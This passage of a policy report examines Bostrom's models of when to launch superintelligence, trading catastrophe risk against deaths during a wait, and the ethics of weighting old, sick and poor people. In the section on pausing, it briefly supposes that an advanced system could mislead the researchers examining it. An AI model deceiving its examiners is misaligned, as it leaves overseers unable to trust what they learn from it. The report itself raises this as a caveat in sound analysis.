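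- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance (not the discount rate, for which economists use the same letter). If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes *r* about 0.105.
- *t* is the number of years until the launch, and *t*\* is the best choice of *t*.

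A person's expected remaining years are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − *e*<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*₀*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The part before the plus sign is the life she can expect during the wait. The part after it is her chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the length of the life that follows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch time:

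*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, she should want to launch immediately. Put another way, she should wait only until the risk has fallen to (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent risk of failure, and the risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts it to 18 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. But someone with 40 years left has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that had an 80 per cent chance of success, a loss of two points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is only about eight months.

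If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is 9.4 years. It drops to 3.9 years if researchers can halve the risk every year, because they finish the work sooner. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, since many people would die waiting for very little extra safety. Long waits are best only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

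The launch is still dangerous when the waiting ends. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, it is about 19 per cent at launch, even if it started much higher. If it starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after nearly nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 per cent. The average person in the model can still expect more than 770 further years of life, nearly all of them in the futures where the launch succeeds.

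### People with different numbers of years left

Bostrom uses one average hazard for the whole population, though he says that old and sick people should prefer earlier dates. The table below shows this report's own calculations, which apply his formula to four people separately. They assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and that each person cares only about her own expected years of life.

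| Expected years left | Hazard per year | Waits only if the risk is above | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.7% | 13% | 4 years | 13 years |
| 40 | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | None | 4 years |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | None | 4 months |

These people also differ in how much the launch date matters to them. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, each can expect 1,120 more years of life if the launch happens today. Waiting four years adds about 22 years, or 2 per cent, for the person with 60 years left. The same wait takes about 301 years, or 27 per cent, from the person with ten years left, mainly because she has a one-in-three chance of dying before the launch. For the person with 40 years left, the ideal wait of eight months adds less than a year of expected life compared with an immediate launch, so the choice between them hardly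 matters to her.

The wait that is best for the young may be only slightly better for them than a shorter one, but much worse for the old. So people who agree about the danger and care only about their own survival could still want launch dates years apart. The right choice for a society also depends on how many people are in each group and whether the worse off have priority.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

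Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. When Bostrom discounts future years by 3 per cent annually, the best waits become longer, because the discount removes most of the value of living for 1,400 years. Without discounting, the later life is worth 35 times as much as the present one, but at 3 per cent it is worth, by my calculation, only about 1.8 times as much, so people have far less reason to gamble for it.

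A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each year would be twice as good as a year now, people have more to gain and less reason to wait. But once the gain is very large, making it ten or a thousand times larger hardly changes the best date, because only the chance of reaching it alive still matters. A large difference in quality can even reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person wants the good years to start soon.

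Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that additional years are worth less to people who already expect many. He uses a standard formula in which a life of *x* quality-adjusted years is worth *x*<sup>0.74</sup>, so a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. The exponent comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. Those economists presumably asked about lifespans that people could imagine having, and no one knows how the same people would value their thousandth year.

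The table shows how his results change as he adds each feature, for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Features included | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years |
| Adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

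Changing the assumptions about discounting and the quality of later life moves the best wait by a few years if safety progress is moderate, but by decades if it is very slow. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait goes from nothing to 29 years when Bostrom adds discounting, and back to nothing when he also makes later life twice as good. If safety research turns out to be hard, people who disagree only about such assumptions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

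### Pausing once the system exists

The models so far assume that the risk falls at a steady rate. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom separates the time until a laboratory has a system it could launch from any deliberate pause after that. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after the system exists, when they can examine it and use its abilities in their own work. In his scenarios, very rapid progress lasts weeks or months, and fast progress continues for about another year, until the easy problems run out.

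The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. If the decision-maker can also change how quickly the laboratory reaches that stage, it is often best to speed up so that the period of fast learning comes sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Such a pause delays wide use rather than development, so the people waiting would know a working system existed. A patient might find that harder to accept than a delay in research whose outcome nobody knew.

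Another version of the model includes safety tests. The system's true risk at the start could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, and each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment. The best launch date depends on the test results, so nobody can choose it in advance. The best plan is a rule to launch soon if tests keep passing and to wait if they keep failing. This rule helps only if the people in charge are prepared to follow it. The model's tests are also too crude to reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

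The preference for a late pause depends on the burst of learning, which Bostrom assumes from a plausible argument rather than measurements. A system clever enough to help its examiners might also be able to mislead them. If so, researchers could learn less from the finished system than they had from its weaker predecessors, and rushing to build it would be a mistake.

Medical progress could lengthen the best wait at any stage. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence. People could then wait 50 years for safer AI at about the same risk of dying as a wait of under ten years today. He doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, which matters because longevity treatment from ordinary medicine would remove much of the conflict between the old and the young.

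### Waiting for values in the same model

This report adapts Bostrom's model to waiting for values by assuming that the launch is already safe and that humanity uses the delay to work out how it ought to live afterwards. Let *V* be how much a year of life after the launch is worth to a person now alive, starting at 1 and rising as humanity's judgement improves. Waiting a little longer gives her a better life if she survives, but she may die first. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for her only while *V* grows faster than roughly her mortality hazard.

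To keep people with 60, 40 and 10 years left willing to wait, reflection would have to raise the worth of the later life by about 1.7, 2.5 and 10 per cent a year, respectively. That means doubling it about every 28 years for the person with 40 years left, and about every seven for the person with ten.

A short reflection could meet this standard. For a five-year wait to be better than none, later life would have to be about 8 per cent better for the person with 60 years left, 13 per cent better for the one with 40, and 64 per cent better for the one with ten. If the alternative were a badly governed world, five years of thought might well make life 13 per cent better. For a wait of a century, the person with 40 years left would need a life about twelve times as good. For MacAskill's 10,000 years, the factor would have 109 digits, because she would almost certainly be dead before the wait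 ended.

The prospect of a wonderful life after the launch makes people more impatient. They have a reason to be patient only if waiting would make that life better. *V* should include only improvements that humanity could not make equally well after the launch. Waiting for humanity to settle its values therefore benefits someone now alive only to the extent that launching would lock in mistakes.

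Bostrom's assumptions give a person now alive a larger stake in humanity's lasting mistakes than people usually have in the distant future, because someone who expected to live another 1,400 years would spend them under whatever institutions humanity had made permanent. Even a selfish person might then accept a year or two of reflection, especially if AI systems could speed up the thinking, as supporters of a "deep reflection" hope.

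The benefits of waiting for safety and waiting for values add up when the same delay serves both. At a 20 per cent risk falling by a tenth each year, safety work alone improves the odds of a successful launch by about 2.6 per cent a year in relative terms. That is just enough to make waiting worthwhile for the person with 40 years left. The person with ten years left would also need the later life to become some 7 per cent better each year. Changes in *V* are harder to estimate than changes in catastrophe risk, because nobody has a unit for measuring *V*.

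### What happens if the treatments are late or scarce

These formulas assume that the lower hazard begins on the day of a successful launch. But Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to slow the medical gains from systems just short of superintelligence. If rejuvenation arrived ten years after launch, a person with a life expectancy of ten years at launch would have only a 37 per cent chance of living to receive it. This barely changes her preferred launch date, because each year of delay still removes about a tenth of whatever chance she has. She would lose less by waiting, however, since the four-year wait would reduce her life expectancy by about 110 years instead of 301.

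The results change much more if rejuvenation never comes. Suppose a successful launch adds only 20 years to each person's expected life, with the other settings as in the first table. At a 20 per cent risk, the person with 60 years left would then want to wait about 17 years, the person with 40 about 11, and the person with ten still not at all. The case for hurrying therefore depends heavily on the forecast that rejuvenation will come, except for people already close to death.

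The models also assume that everyone who survives gets the treatment. Someone with 40 years left would want to wait nearly five years instead of eight months if she thought she had a one-in-twenty chance of getting it and expected no benefit otherwise. She would wait longer because she would face the same danger as everyone else but probably not get the treatment.

### How quickly people would really die during a wait

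Assuming a constant risk of death simplifies the algebra but greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. If people have an average of 40 years left, the assumption implies that 2.5 per cent of them die each year, about three times the real figure of 0.8 per cent. The real figure is lower because most people now alive are fairly young, and their deaths are decades away.

For the population as a whole, this lengthens the best wait from eight months to about nine years, if we keep Bostrom's 20 per cent risk, falling by a tenth each year, and use the actual death rate with a small allowance for people ageing as they wait. The risk at launch then falls from 19 per cent to about 8. Serious danger from wars or pandemics during the wait would offset part of this increase. But those dangers would have to kill people at about twice the rate of all present causes of death combined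 to raise the average yearly risk of death to 2.5 per cent.

The difference is larger still for a healthy 20-year-old. The table above gives someone with 60 years left an annual risk of death of 1.7 per cent, but her actual risk is about 0.07 per cent. If it rose to about 0.25 per cent by her early forties, she would want to wait a little over twenty years, when the risk from AI would be about 2 per cent. An 85-year-old with heart failure would still want to launch at once. Assuming a constant risk of death therefore leaves out most of the conflict between them.

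It also obscures a reason why the wait might never end. After twenty years, the woman would be ready to launch, but the new 20-year-olds would want to wait for the risk to fall further. Bostrom notes in a footnote that if the people who control the launch always come from a group that is neither very old nor very sick, each cohort may have its own reason to postpone. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion, which is the kind of body most likely to run a long reflection.

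### A risk to everyone, or certain death for some

Bostrom notes in footnote 21 that the risk in his models could mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. Critics have used this to argue that if it can be worth taking a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone to gain 1,400-year lives, then by the same arithmetic it can be worth killing 97 per cent of people for certain to give those lives to the rest. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the second plan leaves survivors who could have children.

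Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and the later models add some of what it leaves out. He also said there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the results were the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to in itself.

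The critics can repeat their argument with the later models, where the risk at launch is often 19 or 32 per cent instead of 97. I think Bostrom is right that killing people differs from exposing everyone to a risk. But then we can't use a sum of expected life-years to decide whether either is permissible, because the sum treats them as the same. The calculation is much better for working out what one person should want for herself, as with the heart patient who agreed to her own operation, than what she may do to others.

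The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, alarmed by what he sees as reckless policy advice, makes a related complaint. He calls Bostrom's restriction to the person-affecting perspective "a kind of deniability clause", since Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what the perspective implies. Philosophers often explore a view without endorsing it, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But readers will remember his closing slogan about how fast to go.

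The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Several critics think a half-successful launch is more likely to leave most people permanently at the mercy of a few, or of the machines, than to kill them. If failure could be worse than death, waiting to reduce the risk of it would be worth more, even to someone with few years left.

### Counting humanity's survival instead

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) has nearly the same structure, but its hazard is humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Delay is worthwhile as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch exceeds this hazard. If the hazard is *h* and AI risk falls at rate *r*, humanity should launch when the risk reaches *h*/(*h* + *r*). This is Bostrom's threshold with *h* in place of *m*<sub>0</sub>, apart from his small correction for *m*<sub>1</sub>.

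If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent, as in Binder's example, and AI risk falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity would wait for the sake of its own survival until AI risk reached about 1 per cent. The same calculation, counting only the death of a person with 40 years left, gives a threshold of 19 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, humanity would wait about 29 years, while she would wait eight months.

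The gap also makes it possible for safety research to backfire. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk from 30 per cent to 15. A leader with 40 years left who thought only of himself would have waited before, but would now launch at once, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait. The technique makes the system safer, but it creates an immediate danger by prompting him to launch. Without it, he would have launched only if progress elsewhere had lowered the risk to 19 per cent.

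That harm arises only if he would otherwise have waited long enough for more cautious people to take over the decision or bring the risk close to 1 per cent. If he would have launched a few years later at a 19 per cent risk, the technique has helped.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. As Bostrom summarises the paper, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year, so the choice is when to stop rather than when to start. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who already have most of what they want would not risk their lives to become ten times richer, but they might take the same risk for many more years of life. The planner accepts a much higher total risk if AI also lowers mortality. As in Bostrom's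 models, the hope of a longer life is the main reason to accept the risk.

Economic growth can also make humanity safer. In a 2020 paper that Bostrom cites, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies spend more on protecting themselves. Faster growth could then shorten the period in which humanity can build doomsday technologies but is not yet rich enough to guard against them, even if it raises the risk in the near term. If he is right, a delay that slowed the whole economy might lead to more deaths without making anyone safer in the long run.

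### When a month of pause is worth most

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Gan (2026), offers an alternative to Bostrom's preference for a late pause. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model, running the current system and each step to a stronger one are both dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later systems less dangerous.

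Suppose that a laboratory pauses for a month and then resumes the path it would have followed. If *m* is the knowledge gained in the month, *A* the total danger still ahead and *w* the danger of running the current system for another month, the pause is worth about

*v* = *mA* − *w*.

A pause is more useful early in development. The current system is still weak, so *w* is small, and nearly all the danger lies ahead, so the new knowledge can reduce more of it. In Gan's main scenario, which lasts 18 months at full speed, a month of pause helps most at the start. By about month 16 it does more harm than good, because the system is already dangerous to run and little development remains.

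A later pause can still be better if stronger systems make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects, and if knowledge from early systems loses its value. When Gan assumes that productivity triples over the period and half the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a year's pause moves to about month nine. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 per cent, from 30 per cent for a pause at the start. If productivity triples but no knowledge is lost, the best date doesn't change.

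Gan and Bostrom disagree less than it appears. Gan's period starts when an AI can first do all of a software engineer's work, rather than today, and that may be fairly late in Bostrom's first phase. Both would allow rapid progress up to some point and then a pause. But Bostrom would usually have the laboratory finish the system first, and Gan's results suggest that this could mean taking most of the risk before the pause.

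Gan's figures follow from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a strict safety regime, which Gan represents as a year's pause at the start. The model is therefore not independent evidence that a year's pause would reduce the risk by that much. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and if the research achieves nothing, a pause only prolongs people's exposure to the current system. In later work (2025), as Gan describes it, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk, which raises the same difficulty.

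Gan counts the services that customers lose during a wait, but leaves out the people who die of other causes. We can add them by combining Gan's scenario with the hazards used earlier. If a year's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, a person with ten years left sees her chance of living to a successful outcome rise from 25 to 54 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe starts at only 5 per cent, and safety research is just as productive, the pause lowers it to about 2 per cent. The chance for the person with ten years left then falls from 95 to 89 per cent, while that of a person with 40 years left rises very slightly.

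## Whether the old and the sick have the stronger claim

An 85-year-old with heart failure loses far more by waiting than a healthy 20-year-old, but her loss doesn't necessarily decide the matter. She has already had a long life, and a launch that went wrong would end the 20-year-old's life at 20. Utilitarians would add up what each of them gains or loses. Prioritarians think the same benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, so they first have to decide which of the two is worse off. Philosophers and health economists have argued about this for forty years, mostly when discussing who should get kidney machines and hospital beds.

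### Extra weight for the worse off

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the optimal wait before launch. He counts the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable as worse off. They have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and the old and the sick can't wait for the odds to improve.

This priority is separate from the idea that an extra year does more good for someone who has few. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a gift of a hundred dollars. A poor man usually benefits more from the money than a rich man. But suppose the rich man has no cash and needs a taxi home, so he would benefit just as much. A prioritarian would still give the money to the poor man, because his life is going worse overall.

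The weights can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of a four-year wait, someone with 60 years left gained about 22 years of life expectancy and someone with ten years left lost 301. If everyone's years count equally, the wait is worthwhile only if the population has at least 14 people of the first kind for every one of the second. The required ratio rises to 28 to one if the years of the person with less time left count double, and falls to seven to one if the other person's years count double instead.

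People's wishes may differ from their interests. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchild's sake. Old people mostly care about people younger than themselves, so Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to what the old want would also slightly increase the weight given to the interests of the young.

### Four ways to count a life

Bostrom considers four ways that the length of a person's life could make her well or badly off. The table applies them to four invented people, assuming that superintelligence never arrives but ordinary medicine keeps improving.

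| Person | Years left | Years had | Total years | Years short of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 70 | 20 | 90 | None |
| 85-year-old with heart failure | 3 | 85 | 88 | None |
| 45-year-old with terminal cancer | 3 | 45 | 48 | 22 |
| Ten-year-old with a fatal disease | 3 | 10 | 13 | 57 |

If we count the years people have left, the 85-year-old is much worse off than the 20-year-old, so her interests get more weight and the best wait becomes shorter. If we instead count the years people have already had, she is the best-off person in the table, which favours a longer wait.

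Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to compare people's claims only by the years they have already lived. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30. A single dose of a treatment would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived fewer years. Bostrom thinks their claims are equal or, if anything, that the 20-year-old's is stronger because he has less time left without the treatment.

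Counting total years makes the two patients equal, since both will otherwise die at 30. Bostrom expects people of about 80 in rich countries to have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of further medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than a newborn is likely to. Most people are well under 80, so this measure gives less weight to the young on the whole and shortens the best wait. In poor countries, where more infants die, newborns can also expect short lives, and Bostrom leaves the overall effect there open.

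However, healthy people and old people differ little in total years of life, and the two-year gap between the first two people in the table can't justify much extra weight. If ordinary medicine let everyone alive in thirty years live to 200, the 20-year-old's total would be 200, but the 85-year-old would still die at 88, long before the breakthrough. Bostrom points out that people in her position would then count as far more unfortunate than before, so the prospect of such a breakthrough would strengthen their claim to an early launch.

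His fourth measure, "full cup", treats death before about 70 as bad but further years as adding little. It would make the best launch date much later. A failed launch would take away young people's chance of reaching 70, while the old would lose little. A successful launch would also be worth less, because most of the 1,400 years it might bring would hardly count, although a better quality of life still would.

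Bostrom weights people by how long they would live without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead use how long they actually live. That makes a failed launch much worse, because it would kill every child on Earth. Suppose that doubling the length of a life counts the same whether it goes from 20 years to 40 or from 40 to 80. The highest risk of failure at which the 20-year-old in the table should prefer a launch today to none then drops from 95 per cent to about 65 per cent. For the 85-year-old, it stays above 98 per cent. So people who agree to count total years and to give priority to those with the fewest could still disagree about whether this favours the old or the young.

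### Fair innings

The philosopher John Harris gave the best-known argument for putting the young first, though it did not convince him. In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) begins with two patients, a widower of 70 and a mother of 40, who both need the only place on a dialysis programme. He first argues against considering their ages at all, because everyone who wants to live has the rest of her life ahead of her, and it is precious to her however short it turns out to be. If a fire trapped a class of students aged 17 to 55 and rescuers could save only some of them, shouting "youngest first" would seem invidious.

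Yet it also seems unfair for someone who has had a long and happy life to take the last available place from someone who has not. Harris considers the fair innings argument, a metaphor from cricket. On this view, a fair share of life is, say, 70 years, and anyone who dies sooner has missed out. Any years beyond that are a bonus, which others may cancel if that is the only way to help someone else reach 70.

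But a 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old can use the same reasoning, since 40 years looks like a fair innings to her. If we accept this, the threshold falls towards zero and the youngest patient always wins. Harris considers the reply that if most people need seven minutes to run a mile, someone who gets four minutes has no fairer a chance than someone who gets three. He thinks this has some force but isn't a good analogy, because people also value the distance they cover in life. He would use fair innings only to choose between people who are clearly old and people who clearly are not, and only as a "counsel of despair" when it is impossible to save them all.

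The economist Alan Williams was much keener on the idea. Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, applied it to the quality of a person's whole life as well as its length, and concluded that it called for more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. Williams (2001), in *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse*, proposed asking the public how much more. In his example, two groups of equal size have life expectancies of 78 and 73, and people choose whether a government should give everyone two more years or give four to the worse-off group and none to the other. Researchers then reduce the four years step by step until those who favoured the worse-off group switch, which shows how much total health they would give up for equality. Williams accepted that his view applied to him too, and *One and done?*, an article on repeated access to scarce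 treatments, quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

The prospect of rejuvenation removes one of the usual reasons for preferring younger patients. *Healthcare Priorities* distinguishes fairness from efficiency, which favours the young because treating them usually adds more years of life. But if a successful launch gave everyone a young body, an 85-year-old would gain as many years as a 20-year-old, and only the fairness argument would still favour the young.

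In *Fair Innings*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2025) surveyed people online in France about this kind of case, in which a younger and an older patient would gain the same number of years. About 40 to 55 per cent would treat the younger patient, and another 30 to 35 per cent had no preference. Many people also seem willing to accept the sliding threshold that worried Harris. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a strong preference for saving younger people even when the younger and older person would live equally long afterwards.

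According to Adler and colleagues, prioritarianism can justify this preference if it is applied to wellbeing over whole lives. That seems to contradict Bostrom, who thinks that counting total years favours the old in rich countries. But the hospital patients are both about to die, so the younger one will have had the shorter life. The healthy 20-year-old waiting for superintelligence isn't dying and will probably live to 90 without it. Under fair innings, she has no reason to complain if the 85-year-old is cured soon, but she has a strong complaint against a launch that might kill her at 20.

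So the fair innings argument is a good reason to wait for safety while the danger is still large, but a poor reason to wait for humanity to settle its values once a launch is safe. The people who would miss out on a normal lifespan because of that second delay are children and middle-aged people with fatal illnesses, and they would want the delay to end.

Critics such as Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, regard the argument as an attempt to make ageism look egalitarian. *Systemising triage* found that Australian and New Zealand intensive care guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic gave priority to patients who had lived through fewer stages of life, if their clinical needs were similar. The Spanish health ministry rejected the idea as a violation of equal human dignity, and a Belgian advisory committee also rejected it. Defenders reply that age is a less discriminatory criterion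 than most, because everyone who is now old was once young and would have had priority then. That reply works for a health service that lasts for generations, but not for a single launch of superintelligence, because today's 85-year-olds never had priority for rejuvenation when they were young.

### Whether seventy years are enough

Bostrom distinguishes fair innings from "full cup" because a fair innings depends on what other people get. Someone who dies at 40 has missed years that most people have. If it became normal to live to 500, he says, a fair innings would presumably get longer too, and a person who died at 85 would have been badly short-changed. Harris supports this reading when he says that the meaning of "premature death" may change as people get better at postponing death. But on the "full cup" view, years beyond 70 add little to anyone's life, however long others live.

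Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because they confuse age with what usually comes with it. Many old people today are ill, lonely or in pain, and they expect to get worse. They may not much want another ten years like that, but they might still want ten years in a healthy body, with their friends still around. He also cites a study of hospital patients who wanted to go on living even in poor health.

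Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), in *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older*, interviewed 414 patients at four American teaching hospitals. They asked each patient to compare a year in their current health with a shorter time in excellent health. On average, patients valued a year in their current health at 9.7 months of excellent health. Only 31 per cent called their quality of life excellent or very good, yet 69 per cent would give up at most a month of the year for excellent health. Another 6 per cent would have preferred two weeks or less in excellent health to the full year in their current health.

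The researchers put the same questions to the relatives and others who might have to decide for these patients. On average, these proxies thought the patients would give up about 18 more days than the patients themselves said they would. One in five overestimated by three months or more. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to trade time for health. In a debate about waiting, younger people who speak for the old may make the same mistake and assume that the old are readier to die than they are.

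The sample didn't include hospice patients or people who couldn't be interviewed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, and these are some of the people most likely to feel that they had lived long enough. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes another survey, in which most seriously ill patients would refuse treatment if it meant surviving with severe mental or physical impairment. This still fits Bostrom's explanation quite well, since the patients wanted to avoid disability rather than old age.

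The study is good evidence against a strict version of "full cup", on which life after 70 is worth almost nothing. It is much weaker evidence about living for centuries, because Tsevat and colleagues asked only about twelve months of life. The article *Longevity* defends a view close to "full cup" by arguing that the value of a life isn't just the sum of its good and bad experiences. On this view, a person who has lived a normal life may look forward to another beach holiday, but it won't make her life as a whole more valuable.

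That seems right about beach holidays, but a healthy 85-year-old might also start a second career or fall in love. So Bostrom is right to reject a limit of about 70, but there could still be a limit somewhere in the next thousand years. If so, a successful launch would be worth less than his models assume, and people should be willing to wait longer for it to become safe.

The study also does not refute the fair innings argument. An old man who treasures every month he has left may still have a weaker claim than a child to the last hospital bed.

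### The sick and disabled of any age

The ten-year-old in the table has the fewest years, or is tied for the fewest, on every measure. *Access to novel drugs and therapeutics for children and youth* describes citizens' panels on public funding for medicines, which overwhelmingly thought children should come before adults. One member said children had a right to the same time on Earth as anybody else. Someone who dismisses the claims of the old because they have had their turn still has to address the claims of this child and the 45-year-old with cancer. If superintelligence could have saved them, a delay would deprive both of a normal lifespan.

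Planners who choose to wait can also count people's illness against them twice. Harris imagines that he has cancer and six months to live when he is hurt in an accident. The rescuers can't save everyone, and they leave him behind because he would soon die anyway. The cancer is his first misfortune, and being left behind because of it is his second. A planner who disregarded terminally ill people when choosing a launch date because they had so little time left would do them the same injustice.

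Some health economists measure how badly off patients are by the share of their remaining healthy life that an illness takes, which they call proportional shortfall. If an average woman of 85 has six years left, the 85-year-old with heart failure loses half of them, while the ten-year-old loses about 95 per cent of the years he could have expected. By this measure, the old woman's illness gives her some claim, but the child has a much stronger one. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* reports that public preferences in hypothetical cases fitted fair innings best, with proportional shortfall second.

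Disabled people may have long lives ahead of them, so counting years of life can miss their disadvantage. Williams would count quality-adjusted years over a lifetime, giving more weight to a health gain for someone with a long-term disability than to the same gain for someone who had always been well. A young disabled woman could then have a stronger claim than a healthy man of 80.

It is less clear that a sick person would want to hurry. Bostrom says that people with a poor quality of life could rationally accept more risk for the chance of a better one. But Tsevat and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how patients rated their quality of life and how much time they would give up for good health. In an earlier study, they asked people with HIV or AIDS a similar question, and many refused to give up any time. Tsevat attributed this to people adapting to conditions they once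 thought unbearable.

*Health values of the seriously ill* covered 1,438 patients, about half of whom could expect to die within six months. On average, they valued a year in their current health as much as nearly nine months in excellent health, so even these patients thought they had a lot to lose. They might well want an early launch because it could give them more time, but their answers offer little support for the idea that sick people would gamble what they have for better health.

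### Poverty and the years people have left

Bostrom says that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in average years left among people now alive is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but he says it neither closes nor reverses. The youth of these populations is therefore not a reason to expect the world's poor to want a later launch than the rich. On average, poor people would still die sooner, which strengthens the prioritarian case for speed.

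He cites two demographic papers but gives no figures, and the averages could turn out differently. Suppose life expectancy at birth is 83 in a rich country and 58 in a poor one. The typical person in the rich country is 42 and has another 42 years to live. The typical person in the poor country is 20 and, having survived childhood, might expect 45 more. The typical person would then have three more years left in the poor country, even though life expectancy at birth is 25 years lower there.

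The link between poverty and an early death still matters to prioritarians, because they give weight to people rather than to national averages. A 42-year-old in the poor country might have fewer than 30 years left, and she gains nothing from having younger neighbours. The disadvantage also shows in total lifespan, since the typical person will die at 65 in the poor country and at 84 in the rich one. Within rich countries, too, the poor die earlier. *Life Extension and Civic Virtue* (Blake, 2025) cites a US Senate committee report's finding that working-class Americans can expect to die at least seven years before the wealthy.

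Giving extra weight to the poor doesn't always make the best waiting time shorter. A healthy 20-year-old in a poor country may have good reason to wait longer than a rich man of 80. The prioritarian case for speed is strongest for poor people who are also old or ill, or whose poverty is so severe that they have little to lose.

### Who would get longer life first

The case for speed also assumes that the worse off would get the new treatments. Blake, a philosopher, expects life extension to reach the rich first. He notes that wealthier patients have had better access to GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, and sees similar patterns with malaria and cancer medicines. He imagines a treatment that raises life expectancy from 80 to 160, mostly for the rich. Turning 50 would then mean different things to rich and poor. The rich might come to see the poor as a different and lesser kind of creature, and citizens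 who see each other that way find it hard to govern themselves fairly.

Blake says there may be good enough reasons to pursue life extension even if access is bound to be unequal. Prioritarians, who want to help the worst off, could go further, because withholding a cure from the rich wouldn't extend poor patients' lives. Drugs also tend to get cheaper, so a treatment that only the rich can afford today may reach many more people later.

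This is a good reply about an ordinary medicine, but superintelligence could also kill people who would never get the medicine. Launching today at a 20 per cent risk, rather than never launching, would raise the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left even if she had only a 1 per cent chance of getting the treatment, because the treatment offers 1,400 years. But in a population of people like her, 99 out of 100 would face the danger without getting the treatment, and each would lose eight years of life expectancy. The average would rise only because of the hundredth person's enormous gain. A prioritarian should give that average much less weight than a utilitarian would.

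A delay would help the poor only if governments used it to arrange cheap manufacture and wide distribution, and they could start on that before anyone builds the system. If governments hadn't made these arrangements by the time the system was ready, the poor would have a good reason to want the launch postponed until they had. Making the arrangements would take negotiation and money, but humanity wouldn't have to settle its values first.

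## What past delays cost, and whom

The models of waiting rely on guesses about how many people a delay would harm. Governments have held back promising technologies before, and researchers have tried to count the losses. Three especially useful cases are American limits on embryonic stem cell research, the long delay of a vitamin-enriched rice, and American rules on new medicines. The stem cell dispute was about right and wrong, while the other two were mostly about safety and proof.

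### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can turn into any tissue in the body. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first grew them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists hoped to make insulin-producing cells for diabetics and new brain cells for people with Parkinson's disease. But harvesting the cells destroyed the embryo, which many Americans regarded as killing a human being.

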